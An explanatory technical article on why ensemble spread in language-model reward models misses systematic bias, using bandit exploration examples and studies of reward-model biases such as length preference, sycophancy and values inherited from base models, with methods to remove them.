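# Telling epistemic uncertainty from systematic bias in language-model reward models used for exploration

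## What does an exploration method need from a reward model?

A reward model predicts how good an action or a response is. Developers build one when the real judgement is slow or expensive to get. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of adapting a language model to people's preferences, they fit a reward model to human choices between answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. News sites and shops similarly fit models to clicks and sales. Reward models that score text are often built from large language models (LLMs).

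An exploration method chooses actions or queries, such as which answers or articles to collect real judgements on, partly for the information they will provide. It relies on a prediction and an estimate of how far off that prediction may be. Language models make two kinds of error. More data removes one kind, but the other recurs in every training run, and an uncertainty measure can miss it or count it as error that more data would remove.

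### Two articles and their clicks

The textbook setting for exploration is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website as a running example. When a reader arrives, the site picks a headline to show, and the reader either clicks (reward 1) or does not (reward 0). The site gets no data on whether the reader would have clicked a different headline. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treated the choice of stories for Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem, with an article's expected reward equal to its click-through rate.

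Suppose the site has two articles. It has shown article A 1,000 times and received 600 clicks, and it has shown article B five times and received two. The true click rates, which are not available to the site, are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B (unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic simple). A greedy rule, which always shows the article with the better average so far, picks A. Further data hardly changes A's average, so the rule keeps picking A and never collects the data that would show B is better.

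Regret measures the damage. Over T rounds it is the reward that the best article would have brought on average, minus the expected reward of the articles the site really showed:

R(T) = T · μ(best) − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

Here μ(a) is the true click rate of article a, and aₜ is the article shown in round t. Showing A for 10,000 rounds loses 10,000 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 1,000 clicks.

Setting aside some rounds for random trials would get the site out of this trap, but some of those trials would keep going to articles that are almost certainly bad. Slivkins proves that the regret of a fixed trial schedule grows no faster than about T^(2/3), while methods that adapt their trials to earlier results achieve about √T (leaving out logarithmic factors). An adaptive method needs an estimate of how much remains unknown about each article.

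### How a language model becomes a reward model

With only two articles, counting the clicks on each is enough. Counting works poorly when most articles are new, and it doesn't work at all for a chatbot, because its responses hardly ever repeat word for word. In these cases, the method has to predict outcomes for new text from the outcomes observed for other text. Li and colleagues did this with a linear formula on numerical features of readers and articles, and got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the features. A language model can compute such features from the text itself.

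One way to use it is to train a head. A language model turns a text into a long vector of numbers, its last-layer embedding, and then maps that vector to probabilities for the next word. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, remove the second step and attach a small network, the head, which outputs a single number r(y), the reward of response y. If the data are numerical rewards, developers can fit the head to them directly, as Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024) do in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*. RLHF data usually consist of choices between two responses, and there the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects rewards to choices:

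P(rater prefers y to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

The probability that a person chooses one response over another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

The reward model gives each response one score, with no measure of how well the data support it. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for adding such a measure, describes this omission as typical of RLHF reward models. The most common fix is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models, or several heads on one model, and use the average r and spread u of their scores to form an interval r ± β·u, where β is a scaling factor.

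The other way is to skip the training and prompt an LLM for the score or probability. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) have an LLM predict, after each round, what the options not chosen would have earned. Their learner treats these predictions as if they were observed outcomes ("pseudo-observations"), weighted according to how accurate the LLM has been so far. With a prompt written for the task, this cut regret by 19% compared with the same learner without the LLM, on a news task with five articles to choose from.

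Such predictions can also be poor. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used 17,681 headline experiments from the publisher Upworthy, with an average of between four and five headlines per test. GPT-3.5 found the best headline no more often than random guessing would, and GPT-4 with a plain prompt found it in 37.85% of tests. Those models are several generations old, but the paper's point about uncertainty still applies. When an LLM predicts a click rate of 1%, the prediction has no sample size attached, so a learner may treat it as 1 click in 100 impressions or as 10 clicks in 1,000. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 1 percentage point in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so the choice of sample size can triple the uncertainty without changing the prediction. Ye and colleagues tune this imaginary sample size on past experiments.

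### Rules for choosing what to try

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) gives a larger bonus to articles that have been shown less often. In Slivkins's version, the bonus for an article with n showings is √(2 ln T / n), called the confidence radius. Each round, the site adds each article's radius to its average, shows the article with the highest sum, and updates that article's average with the outcome. For T = 10,000, article A gets 0.60 + 0.14 = 0.74 and article B gets 0.40 + 1.92 = 2.32, so the site shows B. The radius is wide enough that the chance that any average ever differs from the true rate by more than its radius is at most 2 in 100 million.

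This rule also stops exploring when it should. If B's true rate had been 0.5, the site would have shown B about 330 times, losing about 33 clicks, before B's sum fell below A's and the site went back to A. Li and colleagues' version for articles with features works the same way, and its bonus is large when past data include little that is similar to the current reader and article. Its guarantee holds if the expected reward is linear in the features.

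Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, replaces the bonus with a random draw. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, start from a probability distribution over each article's click rate. If all rates are equally plausible at the outset, then after s clicks and f failures the distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Each round runs as follows:

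1. Draw one plausible click rate for each article from its distribution.
2. Show the article with the highest draw.
3. Add the outcome to that article's count.

With the click counts above, the site shows A in 82% of rounds and B in 18%. Each share equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that the option is the best one. The figures come from an example by Russo and colleagues, which also has a third option, with 400 successes in 1,000 trials, that Thompson sampling almost never picks. For a reward model with many parameters, the same procedure draws one plausible setting of the parameters, or one member of an ensemble, and then picks the action that is best under it.

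RLHF led to a third rule because each query there is a prompt with two responses, and the outcome is a choice between them. Asghari and colleagues sample sixteen responses to a prompt, compute the choice probability for every pair under each of 100 ensemble members, and query the pair whose probability varies most. They use an epistemic neural network, which adds the ensemble members to one language model with little extra compute. Suppose four members give one pair the probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and all give another pair 0.5. Both pairs average 0.5, but the rule picks the first because the members disagree about it, whereas they agree that the second pair's responses are equally good. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most is "positive"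 and "Neutral."

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, call this rule infomax and point out that it can waste queries refining the score of a response that earlier choices have shown to be poor. They compare it with double Thompson sampling, which draws two plausible reward functions and queries the best response under each, redrawing if the two responses are the same.

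The quality of the queried responses matters more when users choose between them than when paid annotators do. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a live service, where users have to read both responses, from paid annotation, where a bad response is acceptable if the choice is informative. In the live case, regret is the reward of the best response minus the average reward of the two shown.

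### Noise, ignorance and bias

All of these rules use a number to represent uncertainty, but that number can reflect several different things. The two articles are enough to distinguish them.

An outcome is a real observation of reward or preference, such as one reader clicking on article B after seeing it. Even someone who knew that B's click rate was exactly 0.7 could not be sure whether the next reader would click. This variation is aleatoric noise, and showing the article more often does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true expected reward, here the 0.7, and it shrinks with more observations. There is a lot of it after five showings and very little after five thousand. Reported uncertainty is the number the reward model passes to the exploration method, usually a spread or the width of an interval, and it may not measure epistemic uncertainty.

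Russo and colleagues warn against drawing a plausible click when Thompson sampling calls for a plausible click rate. Suppose the site knows both articles' click rates exactly, but draws a click or a non-click for each and breaks ties with a coin flip. Even though it has nothing left to learn, it will show the worse article in 45% of rounds indefinitely.

If readers click independently, each with the same fixed probability, then the model is right and its reported uncertainty behaves as it should. The table shows article B as clicks arrive at close to its true rate of 0.7, while A's record stays at 600 clicks in 1,000 showings and T stays at 10,000.

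| Showings of B | Clicks | Estimated rate | Standard deviation | UCB radius | Chance that Thompson sampling shows B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.175 | 1.92 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 33 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.61 | about 0.8 |
| 500 | 348 | 0.70 | 0.021 | 0.19 | above 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 3,497 | 0.70 | 0.006 | 0.06 | above 0.99 |

A hundred times as much data makes both the standard deviation and the radius ten times smaller. The estimate is far too low at first, but the reported uncertainty is also large, so the site keeps trying B and the error disappears. In every row, the estimate is within two standard deviations of the truth.

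Now suppose that a language-model reward model predicts the click rates, and that it scores headlines phrased as questions, such as B, too low. The developers train the model five times, on different samples of clicks and with different random seeds, and its predictions for B are 0.44, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. The average is 0.45, but B's true click rate is 0.70. The difference of 0.25 is systematic bias, the part of a prediction error that remains after averaging over training samples and seeds. Statisticians separate it from variance, the part that averaging removes. In an ensemble of these five models, the standard deviation of the predictions for B would be less than 0.01.

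The literature uses the term "epistemic uncertainty" more loosely. Felicioni and colleagues define it as uncertainty that more data can reduce, yet they list both limited data and limited model capacity as sources. Limited capacity does not fit that definition, because a model too simple to represent the true click rates keeps some of its error no matter how many clicks it is trained on. That error should be counted as systematic bias.

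An exploration method can tolerate wrong predictions. The 0.43 in the first row of the table is slightly further from the true 0.70 than the 0.45 from the five trained models, but it does no lasting harm because the uncertainty reported with it is large enough to make the site show B again. Large reported uncertainty is wasteful, though, when all that remains is randomness in individual readers' behaviour, or when two responses are equally good and raters choose between them at random. The reported uncertainty therefore matters more than the prediction. It should be large where outcomes would improve the model's estimate of the expected reward, and small everywhere else.

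## Why does systematic bias not show up as uncertainty?

The five models in the last example agree on article B's click rate to within 0.02, but all of them are wrong by about 0.25. The five predictions alone don't reveal this error, and training the individual models better would not change that, because the spread of the predictions measures only how much the models disagree with each other.

### Noise, squared bias and variance

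Call the true expected reward of an option μ, and let y = μ + ε be a new outcome, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². The prediction f depends on the training sample and the random seed. Write f̄ for the average prediction over all the samples and seeds the developers might have used. The error on the new outcome is then

y − f = ε + (μ − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

To get the expected squared error, square both sides and average. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the training, μ − f̄ is a fixed number, and f̄ − f has mean zero by the definition of f̄. All the cross terms therefore vanish, which leaves

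E[(y − f)²] = σ² + (μ − f̄)² + Var(f)

The expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance in the predictions. For article B, the noise is the variance of a single click, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625, and the prediction variance, estimated from the five predictions, is 0.00005. Bias contributes over a thousand times as much error as prediction variance, but the spread of an ensemble measures only the prediction variance.

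The formula also applies to losses other than squared error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use a version that holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. These losses include the log loss used to fit Bradley-Terry reward models.

### An error that all members share

Suppose that each member m of an ensemble predicts the truth plus a common error b plus an error of its own:

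f_m = μ + b + e_m

The difference between two members is f_m − f_k = e_m − e_k, which contains neither μ nor b. A standard deviation depends only on such differences, so the spread of M members is

u² = Σ (f_m − average f)² / (M − 1) = Σ (e_m − average e)² / (M − 1)

The ensemble's disagreement u is the same whether the shared bias b is 0, −0.25 or 10. Adding members makes u a better estimate of the spread of the individual errors, but it brings the ensemble's average closer to μ + b, not to the true value μ.

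No other statistic computed from the five predictions would reveal the shared error either. The predictions would be identical if readers clicked on B at a rate of 0.70 and the models shared an error of −0.25, or if readers clicked at a rate of 0.45 and the models shared no error. Any statistic computed from them would therefore be identical too. In statistical terms, the click rate μ and the shared error b are not separately identifiable, because the predictions determine only their sum.

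The site can tell the two worlds apart by showing B 100 times, because it can expect about 70 clicks in the first world and about 45 in the second, with a standard deviation of about 5 in either case. Without click data for B, the developers need an outside assumption. They might assume that B's error is similar to errors they have measured on other question headlines, or they might have grounds to believe that the error never exceeds 0.1 and widen the interval by that much. The argument also assumes that all ensemble members share b. If some members lack part of it, that part does appear in the spread, and finding out how often this happens in practice requires experiments with real ensembles.

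Training on more outcomes does not always remove the bias. Suppose half of the site's new headlines are questions, which readers click at a rate of 0.7, and half are statements, which they click at a rate of 0.2, but the model's features do not distinguish the two. Its best prediction is then 0.45 for both. After 10,000 outcomes, the standard error of that estimate is only 0.005, but the prediction is still off by 0.25 for every headline. The model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward. To find the error, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes for questions separately.

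A Bayesian model's uncertainty can also shrink while its bias remains. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, a paper on wind power forecasting, show that the variance across plausible parameter settings goes to zero as data accumulate. They state the result for a well-specified model, but add that the distribution may settle on "the best-fit parameter in the function class". If the model is misspecified, the variance then vanishes around a wrong prediction.

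### Five sources of error

Jiménez and colleagues argue that the usual methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because each captures only some of the ways a trained model can be wrong. They distinguish five sources of error.

| Source | Where the error comes from | Does retraining reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best parameters do not reproduce the truth | No |
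| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularisation pull the average trained model away from the best parameters | No |
| Data uncertainty | Another training sample would have given another model | Yes, if each model gets a new sample |
| Procedural uncertainty | Random starting weights and data order affect the result | Yes, with new seeds |
| Distributional uncertainty | New cases differ from the training data | Not reliably |

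Approximation error and estimation bias together make up the systematic bias in the formula above. Estimation bias occurs even when the model is well specified. Regularisation techniques, such as stopping training early or penalising large weights, keep a network from fitting the noise in its data. They lower the variance and usually raise the bias. Suppose the site shrinks every observed click rate halfway towards a default of 0.3. With 50 showings of B, the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated samples falls from 0.065 to 0.032, while its average falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Someone who looked only at the standard deviation would think the estimate had improved.

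Jiménez and colleagues tested the estimates on a synthetic curve, where the truth is known. The left part of the curve swings up and down several times with hardly any noise, and the right part is smooth with a lot of noise. They fitted a deep ensemble of ten networks, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Each network outputs a mean and a noise variance. The average of the noise variances estimates aleatoric noise, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

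In the left part, the networks did not fit the swings. This error raised the noise estimate well above the true, almost negligible level, while the epistemic estimate stayed low. Increasing the training points from 50 to 500 lowered the epistemic estimate further, but the networks still overestimated the noise in that part.

With 100 training points, the paper's deep ensemble deviates from the true curve by 0.147 on average and has an epistemic variance of 0.007. The variance is in squared units, so its square root, about 0.08, is the figure to compare with the deviation. The bias is therefore a little under twice the reported spread. With 500 points, the deviation is 0.100 and the square root of the variance is about 0.06. These figures are averages over the whole curve, and the mismatch is worse in the left part.

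The ensemble also missed much of the variance. To measure the full variance, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks was 0.041, about six times the deep ensemble's estimate. The ensemble's members all train on the same sample, so they also share any error caused by that sample's peculiarities, although more data would remove this error. The gap was smaller on New York taxi trips, where the ensemble's estimate was about two thirds of the full variance.

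### Where the bias goes

The noise estimate absorbs bias because of how the networks learn it. For each input they minimise

(y − f)² / (2v) + ½ log v

where v is the predicted noise variance. Hold f fixed, average over outcomes and set the derivative with respect to v to zero. The result is v = E[(y − f)²], the average squared residual. Since y = μ + ε, this equals

v = (μ − f)² + σ²

which is the squared error of the mean plus the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prediction is off by 0.5, then v = 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, and the apparent noise has a standard deviation of 0.51.

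The position paper's main text gives the limit as E[(y − f)²] + σ². If y is an observed outcome, as it is elsewhere in the paper, this counts the noise twice, and even a perfect model would estimate twice the true noise variance. The paper's appendix has the correct form. The slip seems to come from the notation in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), from which Jiménez and colleagues take the formula. That paper uses y for the label before noise and a separate symbol for the noisy label, which makes the printed formula correct. The argument about bias does not depend on this formula. The derivation assumes plenty of data. With little data, a network can fit its training points too closely, which makes the residuals too small, and Chen and colleagues say that this loss often underestimates the predictive variance.

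A model that predicts clicks or choices between responses needs no separate noise output, because a predicted probability p implies a noise variance of p(1 − p). This implied variance can still include bias. The model that cannot distinguish questions from statements predicts 0.45 for everything, which implies a noise variance of 0.2475. The true noise variance is 0.21 for questions and 0.16 for statements, which averages 0.185. The difference of 0.0625 is the squared bias. In preference data, a reward model that cannot represent what makes raters prefer one response will similarly predict a probability near 50%, as if the raters were choosing at random.

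### Uncertainty that outcomes cannot reduce

Reported uncertainty can also be far too large. The Laplace approximation is a quick way to estimate a Bayesian distribution over a network's weights. On the same curve with 100 training points, it gave an epistemic variance of 4.2, about a hundred times the variance that retraining gave. Spurious uncertainty is reported uncertainty that does not correspond to anything the model would learn from further outcomes.

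When a reward model is trained on preference data with the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that each member of an ensemble can therefore learn a different constant for each prompt, in which case taking the median or minimum of their scores makes no sense.

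Suppose three members score two responses as follows.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Difference | Probability that raters prefer response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Member 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 73% |
| Member 3 | −3 | −4 | 1 | 73% |

The members agree completely about the choice, but their scores for each response have a standard deviation of 4.5. *RewardUQ* describes a common way to bound the choice probability, which compares the top of one response's score interval with the bottom of the other's. With intervals that extend one standard deviation on each side, the bounds here run from less than 0.1% to more than 99.9%. Further choices between the two responses would not narrow these bounds, because the constants don't affect the probability of either choice.

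Eisenstein and colleagues centre the rewards by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of r(y) + r(y′), the sum of the two rewards in each training pair. The fit to the choices depends only on the difference between the rewards, so training can bring the sum to zero without worsening the fit. In the example, all three members end up with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and the spread drops to zero. *RewardUQ* calls centring a crucial step that developers often overlook. However, the penalty applies only to prompts in the training data, so the members' constants may still disagree on a new kind of prompt. Reward models fitted to ratings of single responses, or to clicks, do not have this freedom to add a constant.

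How much an offset matters depends on the exploration rule. The constants cancel in the choice probabilities that Asghari and colleagues' rule compares, and they do not change which response Thompson sampling finds best under a given member. But they do inflate a UCB bonus based on the spread of scores. Suppose the members' genuine disagreement has a standard deviation of 0.2 for one response and 1.0 for another, and that independent offsets have a standard deviation of 4.5. The total standard deviations are then 4.50 and 4.61, so a fivefold difference in how much there is to learn appears as a difference of about 2%.

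Starting weights also affect how much ensemble members disagree. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) analyses linear models with more weights than data points. Training changes only the combinations of weights that the data constrain, and the rest keep their random starting values. Disagreement about a new input therefore depends on α, the scale of the starting weights, which developers choose. Doubling α quadruples the reported variance on the same data. If the plausible true weights have standard deviation τ, the reported variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². When α is three times τ, eight ninths of the reported variance is spurious, although an outcome for that input would still be informative. In Young's simulations, with 60 weights and 20 data points, the variance across 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

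### Does bias belong inside epistemic uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about whether to call bias epistemic. Jiménez and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the expected deviation from the truth, which can be reduced by a better model or learning algorithm as well as by more data. This definition includes bias, and they recommend treating existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a 2026 paper on taxonomy, also classes misspecification as "systematic epistemic uncertainty", which remains even with infinite data. This usage suits someone who wants to know how wrong a prediction may be.

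*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) defines "epistemic" more narrowly, as uncertainty about unknown quantities inside a chosen frame. It gives doubts about the frame itself, including the choice of model class, a third name, ontological uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' epistemic term fits the narrower definition because it is a variance across settings of one model. A developer can calculate that variance, but doubt about the model class has no ready-made set of alternatives to average over. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, found both conventions in the literature, along with many papers that do not mention misspecification, and they point out that this makes the resulting uncertainty estimates hard to compare.

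If models were flexible enough, misspecification would be negligible and much of the disagreement would go away. Large neural networks can in principle approximate almost any function. Jiménez and colleagues accept that approximation error vanishes for such networks, so they focus on estimation bias, which flexibility does not remove. Kato and colleagues doubt that approximation error vanishes. The mathematical result guarantees that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, and the network may need exponentially many units. A larger model class also tends to increase variance.

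A reward model built as a head on a frozen language model can only use what the embedding contains. Reward models that use the Bradley-Terry formula also cannot represent circular preferences, because the formula gives each response a single score. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer response 1 to 2, 70% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. This prediction is wrong by 20 percentage points however large the network is, and with enough data every member of an ensemble will make it.

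Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, responds directly to Jiménez and colleagues with a weaker requirement for the spread. He calls a model epistemically calibrated if, within every group of inputs that receive the same distribution of predictions, the frequency of the outcome equals the mean of that distribution. He proves that the spread in such a model adds no information about the outcome beyond the mean, so it cannot encode bias. He presents this as complementary to the position paper, because his criterion concerns averages over groups and theirs concerns each input. A model can therefore meet his criterion and still be biased on every input. If the members of the headline model predict about 0.45 with the same spread for both questions and statements, the group's click rate is 0.45 and the model is epistemically calibrated, even though it is wrong by 0.25 on every headline.

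Most definitions of epistemic uncertainty share the criterion that more data removes it. Young objects that this depends on which data is added. Suppose a site has published only statements, and a hidden fact about its readers determines whether they click on questions. More statements will never reveal that fact, but in the simplest version of Young's example, a single question reveals it completely. He trained ensembles of eight networks on a noisier version of this problem. Their disagreement about the unseen kind of input fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training because the networks all learned the same hedged prediction, while the true epistemic uncertainty, on the same scale, stayed at 0.368.

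An exploration method chooses its own data, so it could show a question headline. For exploration, whether an error is called bias therefore matters less than whether some available outcome would lead the model to correct it. If the model is wrong about question headlines because the site has never shown any, that error should raise the reported uncertainty, even if every member of the ensemble shares it. If the model cannot represent the difference between questions and statements, showing more questions will not correct its predictions, and a bonus for that error would make the site keep showing them indefinitely. The error still matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the prediction, and Jiménez and colleagues advise assessing it separately, on held-out data or with expert knowledge.

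## Which errors do language-model reward models repeat, and can known ones be removed?

A wrong score for one headline may only reflect an unlucky training sample. An error is more likely to be systematic if it varies with a feature of the text, such as its length, and appears in separately trained models. Researchers test for this by changing the feature while keeping the quality of the response the same, and checking whether the score changes.

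### Five biases in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on five public reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, in which the developers trained several language models with the same procedure. One of these three led RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether reward models rank good responses above bad ones. The fourth is from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model built on the DeBERTa language model. Most of the test questions had a known correct answer, so preferring a wrong answer was clearly an error.

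To test five reward models for length bias, Fein and colleagues collected a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems, both averaging a little under 200 words. They had a language model pad the correct one to about 480 words. A reward model without length bias would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was short or padded, and none of the five did. DeBERTa was at chance on the short solutions but chose the padded ones at a high rate, which suggests that it was rewarding length. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and chose short wrong solutions over long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and seem to have overcorrected.

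Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this prefix than with it. The order of the answer options mattered too, with deviations of 2 to 28% between positions.

The table shows two further tests. In the sycophancy test, the user's message suggests an answer, and the figures cover only questions the reward model got right without a suggestion. In the confidence test, each answer ends with a stated confidence of low, medium or high. The last column gives the rank correlation between the confidence level the reward model scored highest and whether the answer was correct. It would be 1 if the two always went together and 0 if they were unrelated.

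| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion | Confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% | 0.27 |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |

DeBERTa agreed with wrong suggestions about as often as with right ones. The AllenAI model and Skywork-Llama-8B both start from Llama 3.1 8B, but one agreed with wrong suggestions almost twice as often as the other, so the difference must come from their preference data or training.

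The fifth bias is for or against the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable 4,800 responses were under each of ten language models, compared with the median of the other nine, to identify responses typical of one model. This measure correlated with the rewards of all five reward models. The correlations were weak on average (about 0.1 in either direction) but were 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variance in how the reward model ranks responses.

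### Values that come from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for errors that a reward model inherits from its base model, the language model it started as. They had ten leading reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with 53 other wordings, and half of the 54 asked for the worst thing instead.

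Psychologists distinguish agency (pursuing one's own goals) from communion (forming relationships). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words such as "success" higher than those built on Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked about "the worst thing". The differences were a little under half a standard deviation. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

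The same split appears before any reward training, in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to agency and communion words. It is present in both their chat and purely pretrained versions. Christian and colleagues also compared the chat versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 in 21 pairings, with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Relative to Gemma, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

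They then trained their own reward models from the two small base models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted to the end. In a second series with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data narrowed the final gap, but mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's training method deliberately preserves the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its values too.

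The question of what the greatest thing is has no true answer, so these experiments can't show which model is biased. But both models learned from the same raters' choices, so where their predictions of those raters' average preferences differ, at least one is wrong.

### Why retraining reproduces these errors

Changing the random seed does not change the base model, the preference data or the wording of the response, so any of these can cause the same error in every run.

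Reward models in an ensemble can be expected to share errors when they have the same base model and dataset. Every run that starts from Llama inherits its associations, and training on a limited number of preference pairs only partly changes them. If the preferred response is longer in most training pairs, it will also be longer in most pairs of any large random subsample, so each run learns to reward length. If every run has learned to penalize a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", averaging their scores does not remove the penalty.

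The evidence for this is indirect. Christian and colleagues fixed their random seeds, and Fein and colleagues tested finished models, so neither study retrained one reward model many times and averaged the results. But they found the same errors in models that differ in much more than the seed, which is hard to explain by chance in individual training runs.

Some of these errors would shrink with enough outcome data. The gap between Llama and Gemma behaves like estimation bias, because limited data leaves the trained model too close to its starting point and more data moves it further away. An exploration method could in principle correct such an error, but only if something led it to query the affected responses.

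### Removing a direction

If developers know what feature a reward model wrongly rewards, they can try to remove its influence without retraining. Fein and colleagues call their method mechanistic reward shaping. It works on the last-layer embedding h, the vector that the head turns into a score:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as short and padded versions of the same correct solution.
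2. Average the embeddings of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
3. For every new response, remove the part of h that lies along p before the head computes the score: h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

With α = 1, the method removes that part completely. If the head is linear, so that r = w·h plus a constant, the new score is

r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p)

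The correction is large when the response has a lot of the feature and the head gives the feature a lot of weight.

In a toy case where removing a bias direction works, the embedding has only two coordinates, correctness and length, and the reward head's weights are (1, 0.5). A correct short answer at (2, 1) scores 2.5, and a wrong long answer at (1, 4) scores 3. Removing the length direction, (0, 1), changes the scores to 2 and 1, so the correct answer now scores higher.

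If the long texts in the example pairs were also more often correct, p might come out as (0.6, 0.8). Removing this direction has the same effect as changing the head's weights to (0.4, −0.3). Correctness then counts less than half as much as before, and length lowers the score. A correct long answer at (2, 4) now scores −0.4 and loses to a wrong short one at (1, 1), which scores 0.1. Before the correction, the long answer won by 4 to 1.5.

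The method at least partly corrected errors tied to length, expressed uncertainty and answer position. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the five reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, the average size of the correlation with length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. For open-ended prompts, the method used new length directions fitted on 293 prompts of that kind. The position correction clearly helped three of the five models.

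As a side effect of the uncertainty correction, every reward model preferred plain answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it had got wrong. This matters for exploration because the models apparently already contained some information about their own errors, which their general preference for confident wording had hidden. It is easy to remove too much of that preference, though. In the confidence test, full removal doubled Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation to 0.39 but cut Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. Choosing the right strength requires questions with known answers.

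Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% with the uncertainty correction alone and fell to 69.3% with the length correction, the position correction, or all three combined. Fein and colleagues describe this as no significant degradation, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The measured loss of 0.8 points is therefore better evidence than the test result that the corrections barely reduce accuracy.

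The correction failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other damage. As in the second half of the toy example, agreement with the user and useful signals about the answer lie along overlapping directions. The authors expect the same problem with model-specific style, because it is entangled with content and depends on the prompt.

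### Editing the head or individual neurons

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change the head's weights and leave the rest of the network alone:

w′ = w − λ · (w·c)/(c·c) · c

For a linear head, this is the same as removing the direction c from the embedding. The methods differ in how they find the direction and the strength. Liu, Miao and colleagues start from seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They train a small encoder on about 54,000 preference pairs so that each attribute has its own coordinate. They supervise the encoder with simple text measurements, such as word counts, and with rewrites that deliberately strengthen or weaken an attribute. For each attribute, c is the covariance between its coordinate and the embedding over ordinary responses.

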